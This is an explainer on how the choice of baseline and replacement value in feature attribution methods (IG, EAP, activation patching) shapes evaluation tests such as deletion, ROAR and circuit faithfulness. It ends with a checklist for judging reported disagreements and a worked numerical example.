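*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used a deletion test to compare baselines in 2020. It ranked the pixels of 1,000 correctly classified photographs using several baselines, then replaced the top-ranked pixels with either the mean or a blurred copy. Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels.

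The baseline and the test used the same amount of blur, so the distance that IG multiplies by was exactly the change the test made to each pixel. Blurring hardly changes a pixel in a smooth area, so such a pixel got a low score and had little effect when the test removed it. The article raises the question of whether the uniform baseline would improve in the same way if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise, but leaves that experiment to others.

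The comparison also used 500 samples for every baseline, even though scores averaged over many references converge more slowly, so some of the differences may reflect sampling error.

The article also tried removing a box around the centre of each attribution map. All the baselines then performed about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise, probably because photographers usually put the object in the middle, where a random map also has its centre. Including a random ranking shows when a test fails to separate good scores from bad ones.

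The choice of baseline can also change which method scores highest, as the earlier figures from *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* show when a third method is added. The paper's own method, Spectral IG, adds an image's broad structure before its fine detail. Guided IG, an older method, first moves the pixels with the smallest gradients. The table gives their DiffID scores (insertion score minus deletion score).

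| Method | Zeros | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Spectral IG ranks first when the attribution methods use zeros or the blurred copy as their baseline, and Guided IG ranks first when they use the mean colour. Plain IG ranks last with zeros or the mean colour, but second with the blurred copy. The table doesn't give the value that the test puts in place of removed pixels, so readers can't tell whether the blurred copy helps IG because it is a better baseline or because it resembles that value.

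The paper says that subtracting one score from the other cancels biases that come from altering the images, but Picard and colleagues give reason to doubt this. They examined Symmetric Relevance Gain, another insertion-minus-deletion score, which Blücher and colleagues had proposed to make rankings depend less on the replacement. Its rankings were still unstable across 12 methods and 10 replacements. Picard and colleagues suggest that Blücher and colleagues found it stable because they hadn't tried replacements that remove a lot of information.

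The Spectral IG paper also used ROAD, a test that fills in removed pixels so that the model can get less information from the shape of the gap. On ResNet18, SAMP, a method that searches for its own path, came third of ten methods by DiffID but eighth by ROAD. Spectral IG came first in both. Its lead is therefore more convincing than SAMP's third place, which depended on how the test removed pixels.

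### Tests that retrain the model or plant the answer

ROAR ("remove and retrain") deals with unfamiliar images by replacing the top-ranked pixels in the training images and training a new model on the altered images. The new model learns that the replacement value carries no information, so a drop in accuracy is more likely to reflect the loss of useful pixels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes ROAR as one of the more defensible tests, though it takes a lot of compute because each point on the curve requires a new model.

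But the new model may not work like the original. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. An accurate method gives all the credit to that feature. When ROAR removes it, the new model learns to use the second feature, and accuracy hardly changes. The method then scores poorly even though its attribution was correct for the original model.

Bastings and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, took another approach. They added artificial clues to a text classifier's training data, confirmed that the trained model used them, and checked whether attribution methods ranked them near the top. This test can score a ranking without a replacement value because the researchers already know which words matter. However, a method that finds an obvious artificial clue may still miss subtler patterns that the model learned by itself.

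### Testing circuits in language models

For language models, researchers often test a whole circuit, a small set of components and connections that is supposed to carry out a task. In the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues keep the circuit intact, replace the signals on all the other connections, and measure how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing kept)]

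Here m is the logit difference. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone gives the same logit difference as the whole model. To avoid judging a method by one arbitrary circuit size, they calculate faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections. The method's score is the area between the resulting curve and the line at 1, so a perfect method would score 0.

The test always uses counterfactual replacement. To find the circuits, Mueller and colleagues ran EAP, the first-order estimate for connections, with three kinds of replacement: the counterfactual value, the mean, and an "optimal" constant chosen to do the least harm. The first three columns of results show the area for GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 on two tasks, identifying which of two people receives an object and answering multiple-choice questions. The last column shows a separate test in which higher is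 better.

| Replacement used by EAP | GPT-2, recipient | Qwen, recipient | Qwen, multiple choice | Known circuit (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Counterfactual replacement beat mean replacement in all 11 combinations of model and task. On GPT-2 the difference was about tenfold, while EAP and both versions of EAP-IG all scored 0.03 with counterfactual values. On Qwen's recipient task, the replacement had little effect but the method had a large one. With counterfactual values, EAP scored 0.15 and the two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.02 and 0.01. Changing the replacement and the method together would make the GPT-2 improvement look like an effect of the method.

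Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual replacement to do best for two reasons. It isolates the difference between the two prompts, which is a real advantage for anyone studying that difference. It also resembles the test more closely, but that advantage comes only from sharing a baseline with the test.

The test in the last column removes that advantage. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to do the recipient task with a circuit they had chosen beforehand, so they could compare the scores with the known connections. Counterfactual replacement came last of the three. The differences are small and come from a single model, so they don't show that the mean is better in general, only that the large lead in the GPT-2 column need not carry over to a test without a replacement value.

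Exact patching of connections gave even more contradictory results. It had the best score on GPT-2's recipient task, 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the known circuit, where guessing would give about 0.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, since exact patching is slow. They also point out that the circuit test removes many connections together, and the effect of removing each one alone may not predict the combined effect.

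### What the test removes together

The pattern of removal can decide the winner even when every method uses the test's replacement value. Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues introduced, makes this easy to see. It compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change:

infidelity = average over I of [Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

The list I contains the amounts that the test subtracts from the features, and φᵢ is the score of feature i per unit of distance. For IG, φᵢ is the average slope.

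If each perturbation I moves one feature all the way to its reference value, noising scores have zero infidelity because they measure the resulting changes in output. If I moves all the features to their reference values at once, any method that satisfies completeness from the same reference has zero infidelity.

For the two interchangeable heads in min(1, x₁ + x₂), IG from zeros has an infidelity of ¼ when the test removes one head at a time and 0 when it removes both together. Noising scores have infidelities of 0 and 1 on the same tests, so the ranking of the two methods depends on which removal the test uses. The result is meaningful only after someone has chosen which removal the scores should predict.

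### Judging a reported disagreement

Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, across six methods and four tasks. Tests of these methods can disagree too, so they don't reliably show which method is better. The same survey describes work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that one test ranked highest was often the one that another test ranked lowest.

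The survey traces disagreements to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the set of changes that count as nearby, and the rule for passing credit back through the network. It proposes a ten-item reporting checklist so that papers state these assumptions. It counts dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or claim that the result is the one correct attribution. Otherwise, the scores should change with the baseline, because a different baseline defines a different question.

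The survey adds that asking which of two methods is correct usually makes little sense, since each satisfies different requirements. This claim is too broad for methods that estimate a measurable quantity. Attribution patching is meant to estimate the effect of a patch, so if it disagrees with an exact patch that uses the same replacement, the exact patch gives the correct effect.

The following steps apply these ideas to a published disagreement.

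1. Find the reference that each method used, including the dataset behind any average. If the paper doesn't give it, the disagreement has no clear meaning.
2. Check that both methods scored the same components with the same output metric, then recompute one of them with the other's reference. Any change in its scores is due to the baseline.
3. Look for the cause of what remains. Double the number of integration steps, patch a few components exactly, and compare noising with denoising to detect interactions.
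4. Find out what value the test used for removed parts, and whether it removed them one at a time, cumulatively or all together.
5. Rerun the test with each method's reference and report all the results, including those for a random order. If each method wins only with its own reference, the test hasn't shown that either is better.
6. If possible, add a test with a planted answer.

Two methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Li and Subramani scored components in language models with EAP-IG and with RelP, which uses the same baseline but replaces the gradient with other coefficients. The two methods' scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, and their circuits for the same task shared only 23 per cent of the components found in either. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped much more, at 56 per cent. The disagreement between the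 methods has to come from the coefficients or the path.

### A worked example

Suppose a paper compares IG with activation patching on four attention heads, A, B, C and D, and reports that the two rank the heads in opposite orders. It adds that IG did better in a deletion test and is therefore more faithful. In this invented model, each head's activation is a single number and the output is

f = A + B + 4CD

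The activations are (6, 3, 1, 1) on the clean prompt and (5, 0, 0, 0) on the counterfactual prompt, so the outputs are 13 and 5. The paper used zeros as the IG baseline and patched with counterfactual values. The middle row shows the comparison the paper did not make.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG from zeros | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| IG from counterfactual values | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
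| Patching with counterfactual values (noising) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The rank correlation between the paper's two sets of scores is −1. Starting IG from the counterfactual values raises it to 0.33. The baseline caused the whole disagreement about head A. A is active on both prompts, so it matters a lot relative to a zero baseline but very little relative to the counterfactual prompt.

More integration steps won't close the remaining gaps of 2 for C and D. Denoising either head alone has no effect, while noising either one lowers the output by 4. These effects differ because the two heads interact, and IG splits the 4 between them.

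In the deletion test table, each score is the sum of the outputs after each removal, as before, so lower is better. The score for a random order is the average over all possible orders.

| Order of removal | Replace with zeros | Replace with counterfactual values |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (IG from zeros) | 11 | 31 |
| B, C, D, A (IG from counterfactual values) | 22 | 27 |
| C, D, B, A (patching) | 24 | 29 |
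| Random | 16.2 | 28.7 |

The paper's test used zeros as replacement values, the same baseline as its IG scores, and IG ranked first by a wide margin. When the test uses counterfactual replacements instead, the same IG scores rank last, so the claim that IG is more faithful depends on the replacement value chosen for the test.

Patching does slightly worse than a random order even with its own replacement values, although each of its scores is the exact effect of removing one head. The patching scores rank D second, but removing D changes nothing once C has been removed. The best order is C, B, A, D, with a total of 25, and none of the three sets of scores produces it. The patching scores are still the right ones to use for the effect of removing a single head.
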